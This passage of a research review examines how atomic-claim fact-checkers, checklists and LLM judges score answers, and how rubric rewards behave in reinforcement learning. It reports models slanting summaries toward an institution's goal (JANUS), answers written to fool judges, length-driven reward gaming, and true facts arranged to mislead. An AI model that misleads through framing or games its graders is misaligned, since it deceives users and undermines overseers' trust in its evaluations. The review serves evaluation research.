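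*Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) tested checklists with the routine items removed. For each of six cases, four clinicians chose from about 20 items those that helped to decide between competing diagnoses. The researchers then compared 155 final-year students' scores on the long and short lists. Internal consistency rose from 0.80 with the long lists to 0.92 with the short ones. Shortening a test normally makes it less consistent, so the discarded items must have been adding considerable noise. The standardized patients also marked the short lists more accurately.

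Other gains were smaller. A measure of how well the scores would generalise rose only from 0.504 to 0.533. The study shows that a grader can improve while remaining atomic, but it included no practising physicians, so it can't show whether better items would have given Hodges's family physicians the highest scores.

Petrusa would score critical actions, perhaps with a bonus for physicians who complete them all efficiently. He cautions against simply rewarding short interviews, because doing fewer things is not the same as doing only the most important ones. In his example, clinicians had named 11 critical actions for a man with a persistent dry cough. Of 185 students, 94% listed tuberculosis among their top three diagnoses, yet 68% never asked the man to cover his mouth when he coughed. A student who made only that mistake would score 91% on the critical items. Only 14% of the students would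 have passed under a rule that required all 11.

Even with better items and stricter rules, a checklist can miss why a student asked a question. Chumley describes two students who each ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggested migraine, while the other asks every patient the same questions. Both get the points, because a checklist records only that the student asked. An observing physician can see that the first student's questions follow from the patient's answers. Itemising does lose this information, and it gives the routine questioner too much credit even when both questions belong on the list.

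### From interviews to written answers

Whether a grader of written reasoning penalises brevity depends on its denominator. An OSCE checklist divides by the number of items it contains, while FActScore, the factual accuracy measure, divides by the number of claims in the text. An expert who makes ten true statements, all on a 20-item list, gets 50% from the checklist and 100% from FActScore. Hodges's result is therefore relevant to rubrics, and to versions of the claim formula that set a target number of supported claims, but not to simple precision. Rubrics also let a model gain points by writing longer answers, which matters most when a developer trains the model on the total score.

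Omissions are harder to interpret in a written answer than in a live examination. An examiner in the room knows that the physician never asked about sleep, and may see that the patient had already brought it up. Someone reading a finished answer can't tell whether the writer considered another diagnosis and dismissed it or never thought of it. A holistic grader with medical knowledge could supply the link missing from the first asthma note, but it might give the same credit to a writer who had guessed.

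Steps are also easier to include in a written answer than in a medical examination. In a 15-minute interview, every routine question takes time from something else, so choosing what to skip is part of the skill. A language model can usually write out another step with little extra computation, so a developer can ask for the steps that matter and fairly mark an answer down if they are missing. That doesn't help when the model can't put its reasons into words, or when having to write them out makes its answers worse.

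## When every claim is true and the account is still wrong

The second asthma note scored 1.0 because each of its claims was true, although its advice was dangerous. This kind of overvaluation is easier to study than undervaluation because a researcher can produce it on demand by arranging true statements to imply something false. An atomic-claim grader can miss the false implication because splitting a text into separate claims discards much of what connects them.

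### What splitting drops

| What disappears | Original text | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The trial failed, and then the director sold her shares. | The trial failed. The director sold her shares. |
| Cause | The bridge closed because the river flooded. | The bridge closed. The river flooded. |
| Contrast | The drug is cheap, but it damages the liver. | The drug is cheap. The drug damages the liver. |
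| Scope | In 2026 France had 64.5 million people, not counting its overseas departments. | France has 64.5 million people. |
| Reference | Quentin Tarantino makes films. He was a director in the 1930s. | He was a director. |

The France example is adapted from *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) and the Tarantino example from *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024). A claim is hard to check without its reference, because the grader can't identify "he". Removing the scope changes a claim's meaning, since 64.5 million is too low for a France that includes its overseas departments.

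The claims that remain are still clear and true when the order, cause or contrast that connected them is lost. "The drug is cheap, but it damages the liver" and "The drug damages the liver, but it is cheap" split into the same two claims, although the first is a warning and the second is closer to a recommendation. Rewriting claims to stand alone can make this loss worse. One standard edit, which Wanner and colleagues take from earlier work, deletes discourse markers, the words that show how a sentence relates to the one before it.

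A splitter can preserve a connection that the text states outright. One splitter took a sentence about how Liam Neeson gained recognition for a role in *Schindler's List* and produced the separate claim that the film contributed to this recognition. A splitter is less likely to keep a connection that the writer only implied by the order of sentences. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and found no accepted test of whether splitting a claim preserves its truth.

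### True events in a false order

Suppose a company's records show that a drug trial failed, that a director heard about it, and that she then sold her shares. Somebody writes:

> The director sold her shares. The drug trial failed. She heard about it.

All three statements are true, but the account leaves out the insider trading. An atomic-claim grader would give it a score of 1.0, the same as an honest account.

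In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built MontageLie, a test with 1,303 cases, each with four false versions that rearrange true events to imply something that didn't happen. FActScore's AUROC, here the chance that a true account outscores a false one, was 50.5%, which is no better than guessing. The same underlying model reached 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once.

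FActScore's result follows almost directly from its design. The true and false accounts describe the same events, so FActScore splits them into much the same claims. Any difference between their scores is therefore mostly noise, and a better model for checking the claims wouldn't help.

The holistic result is also poor. Even with the whole account, the judge ranked a false version above a true one about 36% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure probably depends much more on the model. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models, which reason far better, so the judge's 64.2% score may understate what holistic graders can now do. Newer models can still be misled, though. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes AI readers that join truthful fragments into conclusions the evidence doesn't support.

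MontageLie's lies get full marks, but its true accounts can too, because each of their claims should pass when graded alone. This shows that an atomic-claim grader misses relations between claims, but not that it undervalues anything. For it to undervalue configural reasoning, a sound account would also have to lose marks, for instance because it contained a claim that fails when graded alone, as "the breathing muscles are tiring" did in the first asthma note.

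A developer who used a chance-level grader to choose among a true account and its four false versions would pick the true one only about a fifth of the time.

The test also can't show how often models mislead people this way in practice, because Zheng and colleagues built deceptive accounts on purpose. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Each of its 160 invented scenarios supplies three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. A model summarises the six facts neutrally, then again on behalf of an institution that wants, say, more people to buy a financial product. The instructions never tell the model to mislead anyone.

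Even when given the institution's goal, the 12 model configurations, which included GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, kept 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But in pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, they put the favourable one first about 11 percentage points more often than in the neutral summaries. All 12 also shifted their wording toward the goal. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

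Giannouris and colleagues suggest that checking which facts a summary covers may not detect this distortion, although they didn't run FActScore on the summaries. The distortion is milder than in MontageLie. Mentioning the benefits first doesn't make an account false, and these summaries usually deserve full marks for accuracy.

### Putting the connections back

#### Order and cause

Zheng and colleagues propose a fix called DoveScore, which splits an account into claims, verifies them against the source, and also checks whether the order of events is consistent with the source. In effect, this adds one kind of combination to the list of claims, which is practical because the designer knows in advance which relation to look for.

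The story about the shares shows how such a check could work. Three events form three pairs, and the false account reverses two of them by putting the sale before the failure and before the director heard about it. If a grader gave equal weight to the three claims and the three pairs, the account would pass four checks out of six and score 0.67 instead of 1.0. The deception would lower the score, but the true claims would still reduce the penalty. The grader would also have to avoid penalising honest accounts that tell events out of order, such as "She sold her shares. She had heard about the trial the day before."

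DoveScore, a repaired atomic-claim grader, reached an AUROC of 65.3% on MontageLie. That is nearly 15 points better than FActScore, but only one point better than the weak holistic grader that read the whole text.

A grader can check causal claims in a similar way. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a method that labels the relation between two events as, for example, "cause", "enable" or "prevent", and compares the label in the claim with the one in the evidence. A claim that a vaccine caused an outbreak would then fail if the source reported that the vaccine prevented it, even though both mention the same vaccine and outbreak.

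#### Reference and scope

DnDScore is designed to keep the context of each claim without grading the context itself. A language model splits a sentence into short claims and writes a fuller version of each, adding names and other missing details. The verifier then receives the source, the short claim and the fuller version, and checks whether the short claim is true in that context.

The paper's example shows why the verifier needs both versions. A false biography of Tarantino calls him one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. This splits into three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential. If each claim is rewritten to stand alone, all three become versions of "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", and the one error makes them all false. By keeping the short claims separate, DnDScore can pass two out of three. It is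 still unclear whether that is a fair grade for a sentence that misplaces his career by several decades.

Wanner and colleagues tried the method on biographies written by 12 language models. With context, the average share of supported claims rose from 35.9% to 51.6%. About 17% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from false to true. One of the few exceptions was the claim that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor, which was judged true until the context identified the sitcom.

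If the new verdicts are right, splitting had caused true claims to be graded too low. This would be real undervaluation, but of a simple kind, since a claim that fails because nobody knows who "she" is doesn't involve configural reasoning. Wanner and colleagues didn't compare the changed verdicts with human labels, and the verifier, a small language model, may have accepted more claims because the new versions were fuller and more confidently worded.

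TriQua handles scope similarly, by attaching qualifiers to a core claim and scoring each part. The sentence about France becomes three units: the population figure, the year and the exclusion of the overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the sentence still gets two-thirds credit and the grader can identify which part failed.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with two other methods on 157 biographies, using a large Qwen3.5 model. TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 for a method that uses plain three-part statements and 0.090 for one that keeps each claim and its qualifiers together. The gain is small, and we can't learn much about whole accounts from this comparison, because the human score for each biography was the share of atomic claims that annotators found to be supported.

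#### Support and contradiction

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) replaces separate true-or-false verdicts with a calculation over all the evidence. Each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each passage retrieved from a trusted source starts with a 99% chance. A language model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and how strongly. The system then calculates the probability that each claim is true given all these links, and counts the claim as supported if that probability is above 50%.

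In one example, the model is 80% sure that one passage supports a claim and 90% sure that another contradicts it. The first passage makes the odds four times better, and the second makes them nine times worse:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{4}{9}$$

Odds of 4 to 9 correspond to a probability of about 0.31, or 0.32 after allowing for the small chance that the passages are wrong. If a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59 and the claim passes.

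With Llama 3.1 70B as the underlying model, FactReasoner's estimates of the share of supported claims in human-labelled biographies were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.16 for FActScore. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore. On four other datasets, where the claims were unlabelled, its results were roughly similar to those of competing methods.

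The improvement came from giving each claim more evidence. A version that compared each claim only with the few passages retrieved for it had an F1 of 0.71. Comparing each claim with every passage retrieved for the whole answer raised F1 to 0.83, and adding links between passages made no further difference. FactReasoner doesn't link claims to each other, and the company's records support each of the three statements in the false story about the director, so the story would still pass.

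Two more recent projects come closer to grading the connections between claims. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* presents a method that links distant facts in an answer into one graph through the people, things and qualifiers they share. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LOREFACT*, argue that most fact-checking research verifies individual facts and overlooks how they fit together. According to Kekatos and colleagues, their benchmark separates the truth of a claim's content from the truth of its logical structure.

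### Valid reasoning that misleads

A grader could check every stated connection and still pass a misleading text. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example of a man who has a fight with his girlfriend "and" decides to break up with her. Most readers will assume that the fight came first and helped cause the decision. In formal logic, "and" means only that both things happened, so the sentence is true even if he decided the week before the fight.

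Their main target is a family of systems that translate text into logical formulas and accept a claim if it follows from verified facts. Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs on France will go up 10%. It follows that tariffs on "either France or some other European countries" will go up 10%, because an "either/or" statement is true if one half is. But a reader will think that other countries might face the increase, which the verified fact doesn't support. It also follows that tariffs on France will go up "if interest rates do not decrease", since they will go up whatever happens. Readers will conclude that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase.

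Chan and colleagues argue that a model trained to get past a logical filter could learn to write such contorted sentences, even if a plain lie would be more persuasive. Kekatos and colleagues accept the argument as a limit on logical fact-checking, but note that it matters less for arithmetic. They cite VeriFin, a system for financial claims, which accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

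Chan and colleagues suggest making the implied claims explicit. A language model would list what readers are likely to infer from a statement, a logical checker would test each inference against the verified facts, and the statement's score would be the share of inferences that passed. Language models might be good at listing these inferences because they tend to make the same logical leaps as people, so Chan and colleagues argue against training them to follow formal logic strictly for this task.

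They haven't tested the proposal, and it has two weaknesses as described. The score is another average, so if a model lists five inferences and only the harmful one fails, the misleading statement still gets 0.8. The checker may also reject reasonable inferences. If someone writes that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates, readers will infer that it may not. Chan and colleagues call this inference acceptable, but it doesn't follow in formal logic, so the checker would lower the sentence's grade even though it isn't misleading.

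## Atomic and holistic AI judges compared on the same answers

Developers of judges that split answers into parts usually report that these judges agree with people better than judges that give one overall score. *DnA-Eval* (2025), which divides evaluation into a splitting stage and a combining stage, reports improvements of up to 39.6% on a range of benchmarks. *HD-Eval* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports gains from a hierarchy of criteria. But *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition for LLM Judges* points out that the atomic prompts in such comparisons tend to be richer and longer than the holistic prompts they beat, so the extra instructions may explain the gain.

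*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives an idea of how much instructions alone can change a judge's verdicts. When Claude Sonnet gave free-form verdicts on a set of reports, it passed every correct report but also every report that had missed a finding, because it had no instruction to check for completeness. With six hand-written checks, it caught every flaw. It passed 95.8% of the correct reports when the checks were a yes-or-no checklist, and 97.9% when they were one paragraph to be read as a whole. With twelve machine-generated checks, it also caught every flaw, but passed only 4.2% of the correct reports in either format.

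The judge's results therefore depended heavily on what it checked and hardly at all on the format. A researcher who compared only the six-item checklist with the free-form verdict might have thought that splitting caused the gain, when it came from telling the judge what to look for.

### Four designs with matched prompts

Zhang's later version of *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition* is the most careful attempt to remove this confound. It compares four designs that use the same judge models and inputs, with equally detailed instructions. Each judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and classifies the candidate as fully, partially or not supported by the reference. A correct answer that leaves out something in the reference counts as partially supported.

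Three of the four judge designs split text into claims. One splits the candidate answer and checks each claim against the reference, another splits the reference and checks whether the candidate answer covers each claim, and the third splits both. In the fourth, holistic design, the judge is instructed not to split the answer and considers correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style bias.

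Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with a list of correct answers. Each question had two candidate answers, one of them copied word for word from the reference. The other was a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, and the first half of the benchmark's list of answers on ASQA and QAMPARI. The table gives the percentage of labels each design got right.

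| Dataset | Judge model | Splits the answer | Holistic | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
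| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

Splitting the answer into claims did worst where completeness mattered. A judge that lists the claims in an incomplete answer finds them all true, and the list doesn't show what is missing. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the partial answers as partial when it split them, compared with 46.5% when it judged holistically and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference beat holistic judging on this dataset by 12.5 to 21.3 points but used 28 to 29% more tokens.

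The order changed on TruthfulQA, where the bad answers contradict the reference instead of leaving part of it out. Splitting the answer beat holistic judging by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and the difference was significant for two of the four judge models that Zhang tried. One of the four, Sonnet 4.6, ran only those two designs. In one example, the candidate answer says that "you have to drive on the right side of the road", while the reference says that the side depends on the country. Opus rejected the candidate when it split the answer, but labeled it partially supported when it judged holistically.

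The holistic prompt still differed from the main prompt for splitting the answer in one respect, its mention of completeness. Zhang therefore tried a splitting prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". On a small sample of ASQA answers, Opus still scored 78% with this prompt, compared with 88 to 94% for three wordings of the holistic prompt. Allowing longer output didn't close the gap either.

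#### What the labels reward

The ASQA labels come from an itemised list, which favours the judge that splits the reference into claims. An answer is labelled "partial" because Zhang removed half of the list, and a judge that checks the reference claim by claim is looking for almost exactly that kind of omission. Zhang accepts that the result is strong evidence that this judge is stricter about completeness, but not that it judges facts better.

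One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The candidate answer gives 28 July 1923, which is correct, but it is labelled "partially supported" because the reference adds that work on the arch did not begin until October 1928. Opus gave the same label when it judged holistically or split the reference, but rated the answer fully supported when it split the answer. Many people asking the question would agree that the answer is fully supported.

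Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and found nine such cases, all on ASQA, where a "partial" answer seemed good enough to count as supported. These nine cases reversed the order of the designs. Against the constructed labels, Opus got 59 of the 60 right when it split the reference, 55 when it judged holistically and 53 when it split the answer. Against Zhang's labels, it got 50, 52 and 54 respectively. The order also reversed for GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

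The reversal reflects the labels more than the judges. Splitting the answer beat holistic judging by only one or two answers out of 60, one person did all the labelling, and Zhang doesn't claim to have done it without seeing the judges' verdicts. In another check, on answers models had written themselves, the holistic judge again agreed with the labels more often than the judge that split the answer. But those labels were poor, because a quarter of the answers that Zhang's program was meant to cut short came out complete, with only an extra full stop.

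The study also doesn't quite test atomic-claim graders. In all four designs, the judge reads the whole answer and chooses the final verdict in a single call, with no formula to combine the separate checks. The study therefore compares a holistic judge with a holistic judge that writes out a list first. A grader such as FActScore, by contrast, would give the incomplete answer about the bridge full marks every time.

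### One rubric or a tree of criteria

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, did use formulas, and compared the results with experts' scores for whole answers. In the simplest method, a judge model receives the entire rubric and gives one score. In "criteria decomposition", a model first turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria. The judge scores each subcriterion, and the grade is a weighted sum of those scores. An optimiser chose the weights that produced the smallest error on 85 synthetic examples.

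Dev and colleagues ran both methods on two benchmarks. PERSUADE consists of argumentative essays by school pupils, and two or three experts gave each of the 235 essays in the sample an overall score from 1 to 6. HarmBench consists of responses to harmful requests. Three people judged whether the model had done what it was asked, and the researchers added up the three verdicts. The table shows the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, so lower is better.

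| Judge model | Essays, one rubric | Essays, split rubric | HarmBench, one rubric | HarmBench, split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |

The split rubric did worse in all ten comparisons. The difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on the essays, but on HarmBench its errors were 1.7 to 2.9 times as large. In September 2026, Marcheggiani and colleagues likewise found that decomposition did not improve on a fair baseline.

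Some of RAND's result may be due to the weights. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimiser overfitted them to the synthetic examples, in which case better weights would have narrowed the gap. Their method also rewrote the rubric while splitting it, whereas the single rubric kept the benchmark's original wording.

Adding up subcriterion scores may also suit HarmBench poorly. The split rubric had three criteria with three subcriteria each. If all nine subcriteria counted equally, a refusal that satisfied two of them would score 0.22, although all three people would have given it zero. This would produce errors of about the size observed, but Dev and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

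Their results also complicate the point about prompt length. They had a model rewrite each rubric with more detail, examples and a role for the evaluator. This made little difference for most judges on the essays, but it made judging much worse on HarmBench, with errors of 0.44 to 0.52. A longer prompt can evidently hurt a judge, so an atomic judge with a longer prompt doesn't always have an unfair advantage.

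#### When the experts used lists too

Dev and colleagues also tried a purer form of atomic grading on two further benchmarks. The judge scores each item in a separate request, and the grade is the total. One benchmark, BioTAQ, has 48 answers to biology questions. Three biologists had graded the answers against lists of up to 22 items, so these reference grades favour a judge that also grades item by item.

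The three cheaper judge models had smaller errors when they judged item by item. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 0.263 to 0.155. But the error rose from 0.120 to 0.144 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.131 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. Most of these differences are small for a sample of 48. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. If so, only weaker judges would need the criteria split up.

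On the other benchmark, which tests whether AI agents can order DNA sequences online, all five judges did worse when grading item by item. None of the judges in the study was a reasoning model, and all are well behind the models of late 2026. If the suggestion about small models is right, current judges should need item-by-item grading even less.

### Legal answers scored point by point

The strongest result in favour of splitting comes from law. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, describe DeCE, a judge that compares a model's answer with a model answer written by legal editors. The editors mark some of their answer as required and the rest as merely helpful. DeCE splits the model's answer into elements and calculates precision, $P$, the share of elements that the editors' answer supports. It also turns the required part into a list of criteria and calculates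 recall, $R$, the share of criteria that the model's answer meets. The two combine into

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

which gives recall more weight than precision. If the editors' answer supports four of an answer's six elements, and the answer meets three of four criteria, $P$ is 0.67, $R$ is 0.75 and $F_2$ is 0.73.

Yu and colleagues correlated the scores of several automatic judges with those of four experienced lawyers:

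| Judge | How it works | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise judge | One score from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |
| RAGChecker | Splits both answers into claims | 0.38 |
| G-Eval | Rates precision and recall overall | 0.42 |
| GPTScore | Rates precision and recall overall | 0.48 |
| DeCE | Splits the answer and the requirements | 0.78 |

The lead is large, but the experts' score was also an $F_2$. For 100 answers, the lawyers assessed precision and whether each criterion was met, and the same formula combined their judgments. Suppose an answer meets three of four criteria but gets wrong the one point on which the client's case depends. The lawyer's itemised recall would be 0.75. A holistic judge that failed the answer would serve the client well, but its correlation with the experts would fall.

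The lawyers also gave overall scores to all 224 of GPT-4o's answers, but the main comparison uses their itemised scores. In addition, the pointwise judge had only five grades to choose from, and it gave the top one to 71.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Scores bunched this closely can't track fine differences between answers, however well the judge has read them.

Splitting alone doesn't explain DeCE's success either. RAGChecker also splits answers into claims, and it did slightly worse than the two judges that rated precision and recall without splitting anything. Yu and colleagues attribute this to RAGChecker treating every claim as equally important, while DeCE's recall depends on what the editors had marked as required. Much of the advantage may therefore come from better information about what a good answer must contain. The lawyers changed only about 12% of the 979 criteria that the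 judge model had extracted, so using this information took little extra work once the editors had written it down.

DeCE can also undervalue good legal reasoning. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that when an answer rests on a valid precedent or line of argument that the editors didn't include, DeCE counts those sound elements as unsupported. This is one reason they gave precision less weight. The two models with the best recall had a median precision of about 0.42, but nobody has worked out how much of the shortfall was valid law that the editors had left out. DeCE doesn't score the quality of the argument. Its developers still use it and cite the same validation in *Thomson* (2026), a report on their newer models.

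### One criterion at a time or all at once

Rao and Callison-Burch provide the cleanest test of whether judges should receive criteria separately, because they kept the wording of the criteria constant. Three inexpensive 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged about 5,000 text-criterion pairs, with texts that included chemistry answers, health advice and learners' essays. The judge received one criterion per request in one set of runs and the whole rubric in the other, but gave a verdict on each criterion in both.

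Their main purpose was to compare these judges with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns probabilities and writes no text. Jev's verdicts were the same in both sets of comparisons, so it can serve as a baseline. Against judges that saw one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly more accurate in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. Against judges that saw the whole rubric, it was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in three. Neither way of presenting the criteria gave the judges a general advantage, although gains on some texts may have offset losses on others. Judging one criterion at a time cost about 1.8 times as much as judging with the whole rubric for the GPT and Gemini models, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek.

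The human labels are also itemised, one for each criterion. This is fair to both methods, since both return the same kind of verdict. But it means the experiment covers only the scoring of individual criteria, not what happens when a formula combines the scores. A judge that saw the whole rubric might detect that a strength in one area made up for a weakness in another, but the experiment had no overall human grade against which this could count in its favour.

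*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) examines how to combine a judge's separate scores. It used scores from a small DeepSeek model to choose between candidate answers. With the same scores, one rule did 10 percentage points worse than a majority vote and another did 6.7 points better. The better rule kept a default answer unless there was evidence for a rival in the source text. It overruled the default in eight of 30 cases and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These differences amount to only three and two questions out of 30, so they are weak evidence. They are consistent with the paper's more general finding that separate scores were useful for sorting answers into groups, but not after a formula had added them back into a single number.

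### How the labels affect the result

Comparing the studies by their labels shows a pattern, though not a perfect one.

| Comparison | Reference labels | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, constructed labels (Zhang) | Itemised | Splits the reference, then holistic |
| 60 hand-labelled answers (Zhang) | Overall | Splits the answer, by one or two answers |
| Essays (Dev and colleagues) | Overall | Holistic |
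| HarmBench (Dev and colleagues) | Overall | Holistic |
| BioTAQ (Dev and colleagues) | Itemised | Depends on the judge model |
| Legal answers (Yu and colleagues) | Itemised | Splits the answer and the requirements |
| Nine sets of texts (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Itemised | No general difference |

The two large wins for splitting, on ASQA and on the legal answers, were both measured against itemised labels, and both winning judges also had a list of what a complete answer should contain. On ASQA, a judge that split only the candidate's own claims did worse than holistic judging even though the labels were itemised, so itemised labels don't help every atomic judge.

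None of these studies chose answers because their value depended on how their claims combined. ASQA and QAMPARI test whether an answer includes a set of facts, and each fact counts the same regardless of which others are present. MontageLie presents true events in a misleading order, so it does depend on how claims relate, but its holistic judge had to detect deception rather than recognise good reasoning. Some of the legal questions require complex reasoning, but DeCE checks the individual points, not the argument that connects them.

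The essays come closest to testing this question, because experts who give an argumentative essay one overall score can consider how its points support each other. The holistic judges matched those scores better than the judges using a split rubric. But the published errors are averages of absolute differences, so they don't show whether scores from the split rubric were too low or too high. A serious problem with a few essays would also barely change the average. If five of the 235 essays depended on how their points combined, and splitting the rubric added an error of 0.4 to each, the average error would rise by less than 0.01.

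## Training models on summed rubric scores

A developer can also use grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. An occasional grading error does little harm in a fixed set of answers, but during training the model keeps writing new ones, and if the error favours some habit, the model shows that habit more often.

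Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, show that a judge's accuracy on normal answers can hide this danger. They tested two versions of a judge model on 1,000 normal answers and 1,000 written to fool the judge. One version used a program to compare values in the answer with the correct ones where possible, while the other left all the comparing to the model. Both were about 95% accurate on normal answers. On the answers written to fool the judge, the version with the program gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time, and the version without it 21.2%. The difference between the versions is small, but a model in training can learn to produce such answers repeatedly.

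*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures something similar in a medical model. It compares a judge from the same family as the training judge with a stricter outside judge. On 27.5% of physician-written criteria, the first judge passed the untrained model's answer and the outside judge failed it. After training on summed rubric scores, the judges split this way on 44 to 46% of criteria.

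### One verdict per criterion or one score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compare two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. Explicit aggregation is atomic-claim grading with a rubric: the judge gives each criterion a separate verdict $c_j$ of 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted average $r = \sum_j w_j c_j / \sum_j w_j$. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the prompt $x$, the answer $y$ and all the criteria $d_1, \dots, d_k$ together, and gives one score from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to run from 0 to 1:

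$$r = f(x, y, d_1, \dots, d_k)$$

The function $f$ is implicit in how the judge model uses the list of criteria. The judge grades the response as a whole with the criteria in view, so it can let one criterion affect how much another counts.

Gunjal's group trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on a similar number of science prompts. Stronger models wrote the criteria from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 per question. The implicit reward, in which a judge model considers all the criteria together and gives one score, produced the best results overall. The group says fixed weighted sums are easier to control but may be brittle, and leaves the choice to developers.

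The result doesn't show that the implicit judge detected valuable combinations, because the explicit version's hand-picked weights, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one, may just have been poor. The medical test, HealthBench, also adds up points. It scores 5,000 health conversations against physician-written criteria, so a combination earns points only if a physician listed it.

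### More points from longer answers

In November 2026, the developers of KMed-31B, a medical language model, reported a direct comparison of the two rewards. They used each to train a version of the model that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The table gives the results after 200 training steps. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of the more difficult conversations, and HealthBench Professional contains 525 that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant.

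| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| Desirable criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Explicit aggregation had higher raw scores than implicit aggregation but lower scores after the length adjustment, because its answers were about twice as long. The adjustment subtracts a fixed amount for every character beyond 2,000, which on HealthBench Hard is 7.8 points per thousand characters. The raw and adjusted scores therefore imply average lengths of about 8,700 characters for explicit aggregation and 4,400 for implicit.

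The order on HealthBench Hard reverses at any penalty above about 1.3 points per thousand characters. A penalty of 7.8 points is steep, so someone who wants thorough answers might choose a much lower one and still see the order reverse. On HealthBench Professional, where the actual penalty is 2.9 points, about one point would reverse the order.

The developers suggest that an implicit judge stops raising its score once further criteria no longer change its overall assessment. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria. Under a sum, meeting each one adds a thirtieth of the maximum reward. An implicit judge that gives an answer nine out of ten may give the same score after the model adds two more facts. Training responds only to differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so if they all get nine, it doesn't reward the model for adding anything. The developers offer this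 as a possible explanation, and they trained most of their configurations only once.

This finding is about length. Summing scores would produce longer answers even if every added fact were true, relevant and worth the same whatever else the answer says, much as medical checklists reward thoroughness. The finding doesn't show that either judge could recognise considerations that matter only together.

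### Making up for a missed decision

Extra material does more harm when the points it earns offset a wrong decision. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. A rubric that Gunjal's group published shows how it could happen. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky.

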